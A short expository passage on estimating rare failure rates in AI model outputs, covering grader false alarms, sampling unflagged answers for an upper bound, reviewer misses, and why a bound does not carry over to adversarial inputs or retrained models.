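An automated grader is of limited help with rare failures. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a failure, and the grader flags every failure but also 1 percent of the good answers. Of 10,000 answers, it flags about 10 failures and 100 good answers. To estimate the failure rate from the number flagged, the evaluator must know the false alarm rate to well within 0.1 percentage points. Even if humans checked 10,000 good answers to measure the false alarm rate, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the failure rate.

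People could instead check only the 110 flagged answers. This would be an efficient way to find failures, but it would not show how many the grader had missed. To put an upper limit on those, people would have to check a random sample of the unflagged answers. If they found no failures in a sample of 200, the upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged answers would again be about 1.5 percent.

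The bound also assumes that the reviewers recognise every failure. If they miss half, finding none in 200 outputs is consistent with a true failure rate of about 3 percent. The bound applies only to outputs like those checked. A random sample of ordinary questions provides no bound for questions meant to provoke a failure, questions in another language, or a later version of the model. Further training can make rare errors common, so a developer who trains the model further after the check needs a new sample.
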